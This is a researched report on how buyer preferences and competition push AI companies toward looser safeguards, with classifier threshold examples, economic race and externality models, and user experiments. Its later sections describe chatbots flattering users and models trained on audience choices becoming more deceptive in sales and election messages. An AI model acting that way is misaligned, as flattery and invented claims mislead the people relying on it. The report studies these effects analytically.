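# How customer demand pushes AI companies toward fewer restrictions and faster releases

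## How buyers' preferences reach AI companies

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell access to AI systems but limit what those systems will do. They set limits because a model that can help a doctor or a programmer can also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. These limits also get in the way of ordinary customers, many of whom complain, look for workarounds or buy elsewhere. Such demand influences how strict an AI company is and how soon it releases a model. Regulation, competition and the company's own judgement of the risks also matter, and it is hard to tell these influences apart.

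A safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI system will do or who may use it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes several layers, including written policies, model training, tests for harmful outputs, and enforcement while people use the product. Customers mostly notice refusals, in which the model declines a request. Many providers also run a safety classifier, a separate automated system that flags dangerous requests or outputs. The provider may then block the request or pass it to a less capable model (called fallback). A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Usage policies are the provider's contractual rules for customers, and they work outside the software. A loosening is any change that lets more requests or uses through, and it may or may not make the system less safe.

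### Who buys, and what safeguards cost them

Consumers are by far the most numerous buyers. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, and more than 100 million of them paid, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. A safeguard usually deprives a consumer of an answer, as when the model declines a question about symptoms or a lab result, or a weaker model replies instead.

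Developers who build products on a provider's model through a programming interface are interrupted when its safeguards flag harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, about a Claude model on sale in 2026, Anthropic conceded that a new cybersecurity classifier would do this more often during routine coding and debugging. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, describes a further problem for developers who serve the public. Companion apps, role-play platforms and customer-service bots can lose users when the underlying model refuses their requests, and the developers cannot adjust those refusals.

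Businesses supply a large share of AI companies' revenue. OpenAI says about 2.5 million of them use its products, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, says business customers supplied more than 40 percent of revenue and were on course to match consumers by the end of 2026. Anthropic relies heavily on a few large customers. According to its stock-market prospectus, as summarised in Fried's *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (2026), nearly 2,000 customers each pay at least $1 million a year, and the five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A complaint from one of those five matters more than one from any single subscriber. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces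 of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors.

Many businesses object more to the storage of their data than to refusals. Sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a provider that discards each conversation immediately cannot see the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company began keeping prompts and outputs for 30 days for this reason when it released Fable 5. A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data has to notify its own customers, amend contracts and audit the storage. Firms in this position often want zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs.

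Some government agencies want their contracts to include an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the buyer use a model for anything the law permits, even if the provider's own rules forbid it. Anthropic's refusal to accept such terms led to its dispute with the Pentagon, which Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Delay hurts buyers of every kind, but a provider can shorten it by accepting more refusals. It can release a model early behind a broad filter, or hold the model back until the filter is more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) put the delay from holding back Fable 5 at "weeks or months". Buyers who want a model soon may therefore favour a different choice from buyers who want few refusals. A provider can also release at different times to different people. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced one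 model under two names. Anyone may buy Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and goes only to customers whose identity and purpose the company has checked, an arrangement known as trusted access. At its launch, those customers were all US organisations.

Much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to people who are not customers, such as the possible victims of a cyberattack, so a buyer comparing suppliers has little commercial reason to count it. Customers do get some of the benefit. The monitoring that Anthropic describes, for example, also looks for signs that someone has stolen a customer's credentials. Some demand also comes from buyers whom the rules exclude. Fried reports that 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms. Some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which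 a customer sends a model enormous numbers of queries to train another model on the answers.

### The channels of influence

Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no multiyear commitment, as Fried notes, so they can quickly move their spending elsewhere if they are dissatisfied. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time that April, according to data from the payments company Ramp. It also quoted an executive who called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Such shifts are weak evidence of how customers view safeguards, because accounts don't show whether a customer left over price or over refusals. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed to the data-storage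 rule, unpopular Claude models and an impressive rival from OpenAI. That is one observer's interpretation, and revenue totals can't show how much each cause contributed.

Customers who complain give a reason, unlike those who simply leave. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1's lower prices, new data terms and more precise safeguards as responses to customer feedback on those points. But complaints are an unrepresentative sample of opinion, because people wrongly blocked by a safeguard have something to report, while people protected by one usually never learn of it. Complaints will therefore tend to favour looser safeguards even when a provider's customers as a whole are divided.

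Large buyers can also negotiate. Anthropic redesigned its 30-day storage rule with more than 100 of them, including the largest US banks. The data can now sit in cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic's automated systems still scan it for misuse and send warnings to the customer's own staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the participants were a self-selected group of large buyers rather than a representative sample of the market. Anthropic's rival OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*. In late November, Bonifacic's (2026) *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reported that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Until the new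 system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention. If effective detection requires stored data, as the company had argued, this weakened detection for those customers for some months.

Negotiations with one buyer can also affect other buyers. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the Pentagon dispute might lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections.

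Most users never write to a provider or negotiate with one, but providers can still learn their preferences from their behaviour. Chat products invite people to rate answers, and some research sites ask them to vote for the better of two. Providers can run A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions of a product and compare what they do, and they can track whether people come back. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), for instance, draws on aggregated data about how people on its individual plans use ChatGPT over time. When a user closes the window after a refusal, measured engagement falls, so a company that tunes its product to increase engagement may end up loosening a safeguard without anyone having asked for it. Kireyev, who developed a method for measuring how refusals affect users, warns that someone could use it to increase engagement by refusing fewer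 harmful requests.

### What it means to let more requests through

A safety classifier typically scores each request for how dangerous it looks. The provider picks a threshold, and the system blocks requests that score above it. Some harmless requests score higher than some dangerous ones, so in practice no threshold separates the two perfectly.

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests about biology, 100 of them dangerous, and the provider can choose among three filters.

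| Filter (invented figures) | Dangerous requests caught | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 95 | 5 | 40,000 |
| Same classifier, looser threshold | 85 | 15 | 6,000 |
| Better classifier | 95 | 5 | 6,000 |

The strict filter blocks 40,095 requests, and only about one in 420 of them is dangerous, so almost every complaint about it is fair. Loosening the threshold lets through 34,000 more harmless requests and ten more dangerous ones, or one dangerous request for every 3,400 harmless ones. The right choice depends on what those ten requests could lead to, so loosening the threshold might be easy to justify for insults but reckless for pathogens.

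The better classifier spares the same 34,000 people from wrongful blocks and misses as few dangerous requests as the strict filter did. Customers cannot tell it from the looser threshold, because both cut wrongful blocks by 85 percent. The two differ only in how many dangerous requests they miss, which customers do not see and providers do not always publish. For example, Anthropic announced a cut of about 85 percent in Fable 5's biology fallbacks but gave no miss rate.

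Moving a threshold in either direction can make one kind of error much more common. In a worked example about fairness between two groups, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lowers one group's threshold from 0.50 to 0.30, which makes the test stricter. The share of true cases it misses falls from 52.6 to 26.6 percent, but the share of other cases it wrongly flags rises from 9.3 to 26.9 percent.

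Companies can also build better classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that, at the same level of resistance to attack, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5 percent of the questions in a general chemistry test and 26 percent of those in a much harder one, which suggests that imprecise filters affect specialists most. A larger classifier costs the provider more to run because it needs more computing power for each request, and it also takes time to build.

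Models also differ in precision, and one that refuses less is not necessarily much worse at recognising danger. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often Claude models declined to engage with toxin sequences and with benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 declined 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 declined 76 percent and 7 percent. The margins of error on the toxin figures overlap. These refusals came from the models themselves rather than from a classifier with an adjustable threshold, but the same comparison applies.

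A provider can also change which uses it permits. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produced 60 percent fewer false positives than before. It said this was partly because it now allowed customers to use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The effect of this change on safety depends on who uses the model to find vulnerabilities, and for what purpose.

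### Three questions to keep apart

The idea that customers push AI companies into taking risks combines three separate claims: that buyers want fewer restrictions, that this demand changes what providers do, and that the change makes someone less safe. Evidence for one does not establish the others. Customers may hate a filter that the provider keeps, or a provider may satisfy them by building a better classifier that leaves nobody worse off.

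Evidence about what buyers want is the easiest to collect. An experiment can vary a refusal and keep the rest of the answer the same, although participants seldom spend their own money. Votes record which answer people prefer when they read it. Chat logs record what people actually do. Kireyev's method compares cases where the same model refuses and answers nearly identical prompts, so differences in what users do next can be attributed to the refusal. It measures only whether the user sends another message, not whether they cancel their account. Purchasing data involve real money, but they don't separate the effect of safeguards from the effects of price and quality. None of these sources rules out the common case in which a person resents a refusal of their own request but still wants the company to refuse other people's.

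Whether providers respond is harder to establish. Researchers can use economic models to work out when a profit-seeking company would loosen its safeguards, but not how often those conditions hold. Documented cases may show that a policy changed after a wave of complaints, but they leave open whether the company had planned the change anyway. Companies' own explanations come from the people who made the decision, who have an incentive to cite customer demand because it sounds better than following a rival.

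The useful evidence on how a change to a safeguard affects safety is miss rates before and after the change, the results of deliberate attempts to get past the safeguard, and records of real misuse. Buyers' behaviour provides no evidence of this effect. Even miss rates don't count harms, because a person whose dangerous request gets through may be unable to act on the answer or could have found it elsewhere. AI companies hold most of this information, and outsiders usually see only what the companies choose to release.

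## Economic models of when buyers reward or penalise safety

In economic models, competition for customers can make AI more or less safe, depending mainly on who suffers when a safeguard is missing and whether buyers can tell that it is missing. Theory alone cannot establish which assumptions about these two points fit the AI market.

### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it. In an invented example, a business sends 1,000 requests to a model whose safeguard wrongly blocks 20 of them. Each blocked request was worth $1, so the safeguard costs the business $20. It also prevents $50 of expected harm (the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability). If the business would bear 10 percent of that harm and outsiders the rest, the safeguard saves the business only $5. At equal prices, the business will choose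 a product without the safeguard and be $15 better off. Society as a whole, including the business, will be $30 worse off, because it takes on $50 of expected harm to recover $20 of blocked work.

| Share of the harm the buyer bears (invented figures) | Saved by the safeguard | Lost to wrongful blocks | Buyer's net result | Society's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $5 | $20 | −$15 | +$30 |
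| 40 percent | $20 | $20 | $0 | +$30 |
| 60 percent | $30 | $20 | +$10 | +$30 |

The buyer would choose the safeguard if it bore more than 40 percent of the harm. A self-interested buyer wants a safeguard when its share of the harm is larger than the cost of wrongful blocks divided by the harm prevented. Greater precision lowers that threshold. If a better classifier prevented the same harm but wrongly blocked only 3 requests, a buyer would want it at any share above 6 percent. The business in the example would then choose it without any change in the law, although someone would still have to pay to build it.

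The same arithmetic can also justify loosening safeguards. A safeguard that cost buyers $20 and prevented only $15 of harm would leave society $5 worse off, and customers would be right to object to it.

Real buyers rarely know their share of the harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. One of its examples is AI-generated intimate imagery, where the harm falls on the person depicted.

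### Safety that buyers cannot see

Buyers may not pay for safety they cannot observe, even when it protects them. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analysed markets in which sellers know a product's quality and buyers do not. His example was used cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad won't pay what a good one is worth, so owners of good cars keep them and most cars on sale are lemons.

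Suppose, again with invented figures, that half the AI models on sale reliably protect buyers' data and are worth $100 to a buyer, while the rest do not and are worth $60. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay about $80. If the safer model costs $90 to supply, its maker loses money on every sale and either leaves the market or drops the protection, even though a sale at $95 would have benefited both sides. Reliable test results would solve this problem. They would not change the decision of the business that bears 10 percent of the harm, because it already knew exactly what the safeguard did.

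Safeguards are at a disadvantage in such a market because the harm they prevent is mostly invisible to customers. In theory, makers of good products should publish proof of their quality, and buyers should assume the worst of anyone who stays silent. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) points out that disclosure is often selective in practice. AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks and say little about safety risks.

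They also ran an experiment in which participants could delegate decisions to AI systems from a pool that included lemons. With no information about quality, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, improved results enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Even with full information, participants delegated only about 58 percent of decisions to systems that were right 90 percent of the time. A lemon in this experiment hurt only the person who chose it, so the results concern buyers protecting themselves.

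### Ethical suppliers under price competition

Some suppliers would keep a costly safeguard because they think it right. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explains how competition can lead them to drop it. He assumes that misconduct cuts costs, and that business owners value ethical conduct but are less willing to give up profit for it when their income falls. If one shoemaker hires children, it can lower its price. Its rivals then earn less, so some of them hire children too, although nobody has become greedier. Customers keep this going because, as Shleifer puts it, "in the short run people want cheaper shoes".

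Shleifer's argument about child labour also applies to AI companies, although refusing requests loses an AI company sales, whereas employing children saves a shoemaker wages. In both cases, a less scrupulous rival reduces the income that a conscientious owner can spend on restraint. Shleifer expects firms with profits to spare, such as those with a strong brand, to hold out longer. He is also optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct, both privately and through regulation. However, this would not undo irreversible harm done in the meantime.

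In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) conclude that intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences. But they find that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, a group that could include the AI companies with the strictest limits.

### Races to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures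 the enmity between teams.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at

s = μ / (e × n),

or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams an 80 percent chance. Halving the enmity among the five lowers it to 60 percent. Information makes matters worse in this example: if both of two teams learn each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

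This model does not include customers. It assumes that precautions slow a team down and that all the teams compete for a single prize. It applies to customer demand only if buyers provide that prize by choosing whichever company releases first.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model something closer to an ordinary market. Two companies each decide whether to release a product now or test it for one more period. A company that releases first gets a larger share of the market and pays for only part of any harm, so both may release early even though waiting would have earned them more in total. When testing is unreliable, each company may instead hold back to learn from the other's release.

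The advantage of being first depends partly on whether early customers stay. Many of Anthropic's customers can quickly move their spending elsewhere, which should weaken the pressure to release first. But early customers supply data that helps a company improve its model, so some of the advantage remains even if they leave.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race with much higher stakes, in which firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Beyond a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so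 it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for such a race. Three competing companies pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a rule binding all of them. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly. Gan assumed the 18 months and set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. In the model, customers receive the computing power left over from research, and serving them is not part of the companies' payoffs. The model therefore does not measure how much customers contribute to the gap between 18 and 69 months.

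Self-interest can also slow a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each of two firms earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows, but a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Both firms race when the risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and the leading firm waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Being able to watch each other helps the firms hold back, because each can respond if the other speeds up, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once. The firms hold back only to protect their own profits, so harm that fell only on outsiders would not slow them.

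Some evidence suggests that people behave as race models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave the same way, the first to loosen a safeguard will tend to be one that is falling behind.

### Competition that improves safety

Many AI failures hurt the customer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot offers unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency's reputation suffers, so it will pay for a safer model or do extra safety training itself. In Tsoy's economic model, the agency keeps spending on safety training until another dollar saves only a dollar of accident costs. In a simple case where doubling the training data halves the accident rate, doubling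 the cost of an accident raises total safety training by about 41 percent.

Competition between such businesses generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit, because each gains an edge by having fewer accidents than its rivals. But competition can also reduce total safety spending by shrinking their profits, so adding competitors does not always help. The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little on safety, because its safety work benefits every customer but it negotiates fees with each separately and recovers only part of the value.

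Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, which rules out the wrongful blocks that customers complain about most. The model fits a chatbot that needs to stop giving bad advice better than it fits a filter that interrupts biologists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that fierce competition should produce considerable investment in preventing many types of accident, but that AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes.

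Reputation can extend this protection to safety that buyers cannot check before they pay. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) discusses brand names as a way to keep sellers to their promises without an outside enforcer. In an invented example, a company could save $10 million by quietly weakening a safeguard but would lose $30 million in future profits if customers found out. It would expect to gain from cheating only if the chance of discovery were below one in three. Reputation therefore works best against failures that customers eventually notice. It also requires future profits worth protecting, which harsh price competition reduces, just as it reduces the profits that pay for ethics in Shleifer's account.

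Liability can also protect outsiders. If the provider in the first example had to pay for all $50 of harm, it would need to charge $50 more for the laxer product, and no buyer would pay that to recover $20 worth of blocked requests. This works only if victims can trace the harm to the provider and the provider can afford to pay, and in a catastrophe both conditions might fail.

Full liability can also make a company too cautious, because much of the benefit of its product goes to customers. Choi and colleagues show that a single seller's incentives match society's when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If a company keeps $10 of every $50 of benefit its product creates, it should pay for a fifth of the harm. If it had to pay for all of the harm, it would hold back some products worth releasing.

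In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that competition can correct the biases of AI providers. They imagine a doctor choosing between AI assistants, each of which favours the drugs of the company behind it. No assistant is fully aligned with the doctor's aims, but their biases differ, and some weighted average of the providers' interests comes close to what the doctor wants. The doctor tests all the assistants and uses the best one.

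Collina and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome the doctor does almost as well as with a perfectly aligned assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most 2ε, where ε is the gap between the doctor's interests and the weighted average. If the shortfall were larger, the outcome would not be stable, because at least one provider could gain by offering the aligned assistant and attracting the doctor.

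To see whether such averages exist, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 differently worded versions of one prompt and had it judge 1,000 moral scenarios. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about half the error of the best single version. This supports the assumption about averages, but it does not show that AI companies compete as the model requires. In the model, providers care about what the user does, such as which drug a doctor prescribes, and the user can evaluate providers accurately. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) finds that the result also holds when users differ from one another, if providers can tailor their models to each user. If each provider must offer everyone the same policy, competition can leave users with uninformative assistants unless a stricter condition holds.

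"Aligned" in both papers means serving the user. This kind of competition would also benefit a user who wanted help with a cyberattack, and harm the victims.

### When a few permissive buyers are enough

Some harms grow with the number of people who use a product. The damage from chatbots giving bad medical advice, for example, depends mostly on which chatbots most buyers choose. Deliberate misuse can depend less on how many people use a product, because people who want dangerous help can look for the product most likely to give it.

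Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 people want help with a cyberattack. Strict models stop 95 percent of them, and one permissive model, with 5 percent of the market, stops only 20 percent. If the attackers choose models in the same proportions as everyone else, about 9 of them get help. If they all use the permissive model, 80 do. The other 95 percent of buyers can do little to prevent this by choosing strict models, because the permissive model stays on sale as long as its own customers cover its costs. Nearly all of those customers may want it for harmless reasons.

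This argument holds only if the permissive model is capable enough for the attack and available to people whom other providers turn away. Armstrong and colleagues, like Fudenberg and Koh, make risk depend on a single developer rather than the average, but theirs is the leading developer, which may not be the least restricted.

### Predictions to test

These models lead to different expectations about what buyers and companies will do:

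- If buyers care only about their own costs, they will pay for protection against data leaks and bad advice but resist safeguards that protect strangers. Experiments on markets with third-party harm test this directly.
- Reliable safety ratings should change purchases when the risk falls on the buyer. If ratings also change purchases when the risk falls on others, buyers are less selfish than the externality example assumes.
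- If wrongful blocks drive customers away, a more precise safeguard should win them back even when it stops just as many dangerous requests.
- Race models predict that companies will shorten testing when a rival is about to release, and that those falling behind will take more risks. Evidence that companies keep to their testing schedules would count against them.
- Competition should make models more useful to users who can judge the results. Where users reward whichever answer pleases them at first reading, it may increase flattery instead.
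- If the least restricted product determines the harm, misuse should cluster on permissive models far beyond their share of the market.

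## Experiments on what users and buyers choose

In controlled experiments, people dislike refusals, but they don't always prefer the model that complies most. Their ratings depend on how a model refuses, how often it refuses, and what they compare it with. Most of these experiments record opinions rather than purchases, and the refusals in them rarely protect anyone.

### Reactions to refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot responses each. The requests were ambiguous, and the researchers assigned a motive for each one. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes as a humorist compiling a book, or as someone who wanted to offend people. The chatbot responded in one of five ways. It answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, refused but offered help with a safer related topic (redirection),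 or gave a vague, general answer without admitting that it was withholding anything (partial compliance).

The regression results of Zheng and colleagues imply these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to use again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
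| Refusal with redirection | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

How the model responded mattered far more than the user's motive. Partial compliance scored two points higher for satisfaction than a flat refusal, whereas motive alone explained almost none of the variation. However, participants with a harmful motive rated a flat refusal about 0.7 points more satisfying, and 1.1 points more appropriate, than participants with a harmless one. (Zheng and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from individual terms in their regression, but these figures combine all of its terms.) People may accept a refusal more readily when they can see why the request deserved one.

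Partial compliance may have done well because participants saw it as an answer. They rated it only about 1.3 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.2 points for a flat refusal. Customers who later noticed that the useful details were missing might be less forgiving, but the experiment couldn't show this because each exchange ended after one response.

The requests were also mild. Participants asked how vaccines work or how to light a fire without matches, and the researchers checked that even the full answers contained nothing harmful. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how people would react to a refusal that might prevent an attack.

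Providers will not necessarily adopt partial compliance, the kind of refusal that users dislike least. Zheng and colleagues also tested six reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The reward models often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing, and the nine language models in the study seldom used it.

A refusal can also protect the user from a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions each, with responses from an AI system. Some answers were true, and others were hallucinations, which are plausible but false. Four of the five groups also saw either two or four refusals, in which the system said it was unable to answer. These refusals were about missing knowledge rather than danger.

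In all four groups, participants were most satisfied with true answers, less satisfied with false ones and least satisfied with refusals. On a five-point scale, refusals scored nearly two points below the average for answers. Many participants probably half believed the false answers, because nobody told them which answers were false and they rated the false ones only about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones. The results therefore don't show that people prefer to be misinformed. The questions were also not their own, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them.

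When the system refused two of 18 questions, adding a short explanation (for example, that it had found conflicting information) raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. When it refused four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was too small to distinguish from chance. Average satisfaction across all 18 responses was still slightly lower with two explained refusals than with none (3.21 against 3.38).

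However, annoyance with individual refusals did not clearly lower participants' opinion of the whole system. At the end of the session, Nahar and colleagues asked them to rate the system overall, including its trustworthiness and usefulness and whether they intended to use it in future. The ratings did not differ significantly between the five groups. Only people with a strong dislike of uncertainty gave a higher rating to the system that never refused, by about 0.4 points out of five.

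Zheng and colleagues found a large drop in willingness to use a chatbot again, but they asked immediately after each response. A provider that relies on ratings of single responses may therefore overestimate how much occasional refusals drive users away. Both experiments were short, and neither tracked whether people came back.

### Flattery and the choice of chatbot

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. A provider that trains its model to disagree with users when they are wrong risks making them like it less, as does one that trains its model to refuse requests. Flattery can also harm people other than the user, such as the other party to a quarrel.

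Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one of them, 800 participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The chatbot had two versions, whose instructions appear in a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). One version treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

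Participants rated the approving chatbot's responses 9 percent higher for quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. They were also more convinced that they had been right and about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict, read a response and then wrote to the other person. Among those who had read an approving response, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving one.

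In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found slightly lower demand for a more flattering chatbot than for an ordinary one. They gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning before each decision. They then decided without help, after talking to the ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a version with an extra instruction to make them feel confident about their leaning.

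The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62 percent of the arguments it raised supporting the user's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77 percent. Participants found the more flattering version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later conversation, though this difference was only marginally significant. Using a newer underlying model raised that likelihood by more than 5 percentage points.

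The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Versions compared | Approving and disapproving | Mildly flattering and more flattering |
| Subject | The user's own past conflict | Mostly economic decisions |
| Versions each person tried | One | Both |
| Measure of demand | Stated likelihood of using it again | Choice of chatbot, with a small chance of taking effect |
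| Result | Rating 13 percent higher for the approving version | 1.5 points fewer chose the more flattering version again |

Both results can be right. People may like a chatbot more as it moves from hostile to supportive, but excessive praise may add nothing or make them like it slightly less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already give close to the amount of validation users like best. Complaints about an unusually flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025 fit that explanation.

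The subject of the conversation may also matter. Someone deciding how to invest can benefit from an argument they had overlooked, and the ordinary chatbot supplied such arguments. It brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Making the chatbot more flattering removed most of the convergence in choices. Someone who wants to hear that a quarrel was not their fault may value agreement more than information, and may never find out that the advice was bad.

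Neither study compares an ordinary chatbot with a candid but friendly one, which is the choice facing a provider that wants to reduce flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version because people often took neutral responses as approval. Their results show that a provider would lose favour if its chatbot condemned users, but not how much it would lose if the chatbot were somewhat franker. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that a provider would gain little from more flattery. They also tested 54 other models and found that all favoured the user's leaning, and that this tendency had not increased significantly since 2024.

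### Training a model to win an audience

Preferences can also change a model directly if a company trains it on the answers people choose. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this with two small open models, Qwen and Llama, which wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news.

A simulated audience of 20 characters, all played by another language model, read two versions of each message, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the winning messages. In a second training method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Finally, they compared the trained models with the originals on new material, using a separate language model to look for deception. They instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

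These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and type of deception | Model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
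| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention that material. The audience did not have the description, so an invented advantage was as persuasive as a real one. A seller that gives buyers what they choose can therefore end up deceiving them, which is another form of Akerlof's problem of unobservable quality.

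The increases sound larger as percentages than as counts. El and Zou report a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, from about 23 pitches to about 27 out of 1,024. Their abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but that gain comes from the other training method, under which deception rose by 5.7 percent. For Qwen, deception in sales increased although the model won hardly any more customers. The automatic check for misrepresentation agreed with human judgement on 18 of 20 examples, and even a small error rate matters when only 2 percent of pitches are deceptive.

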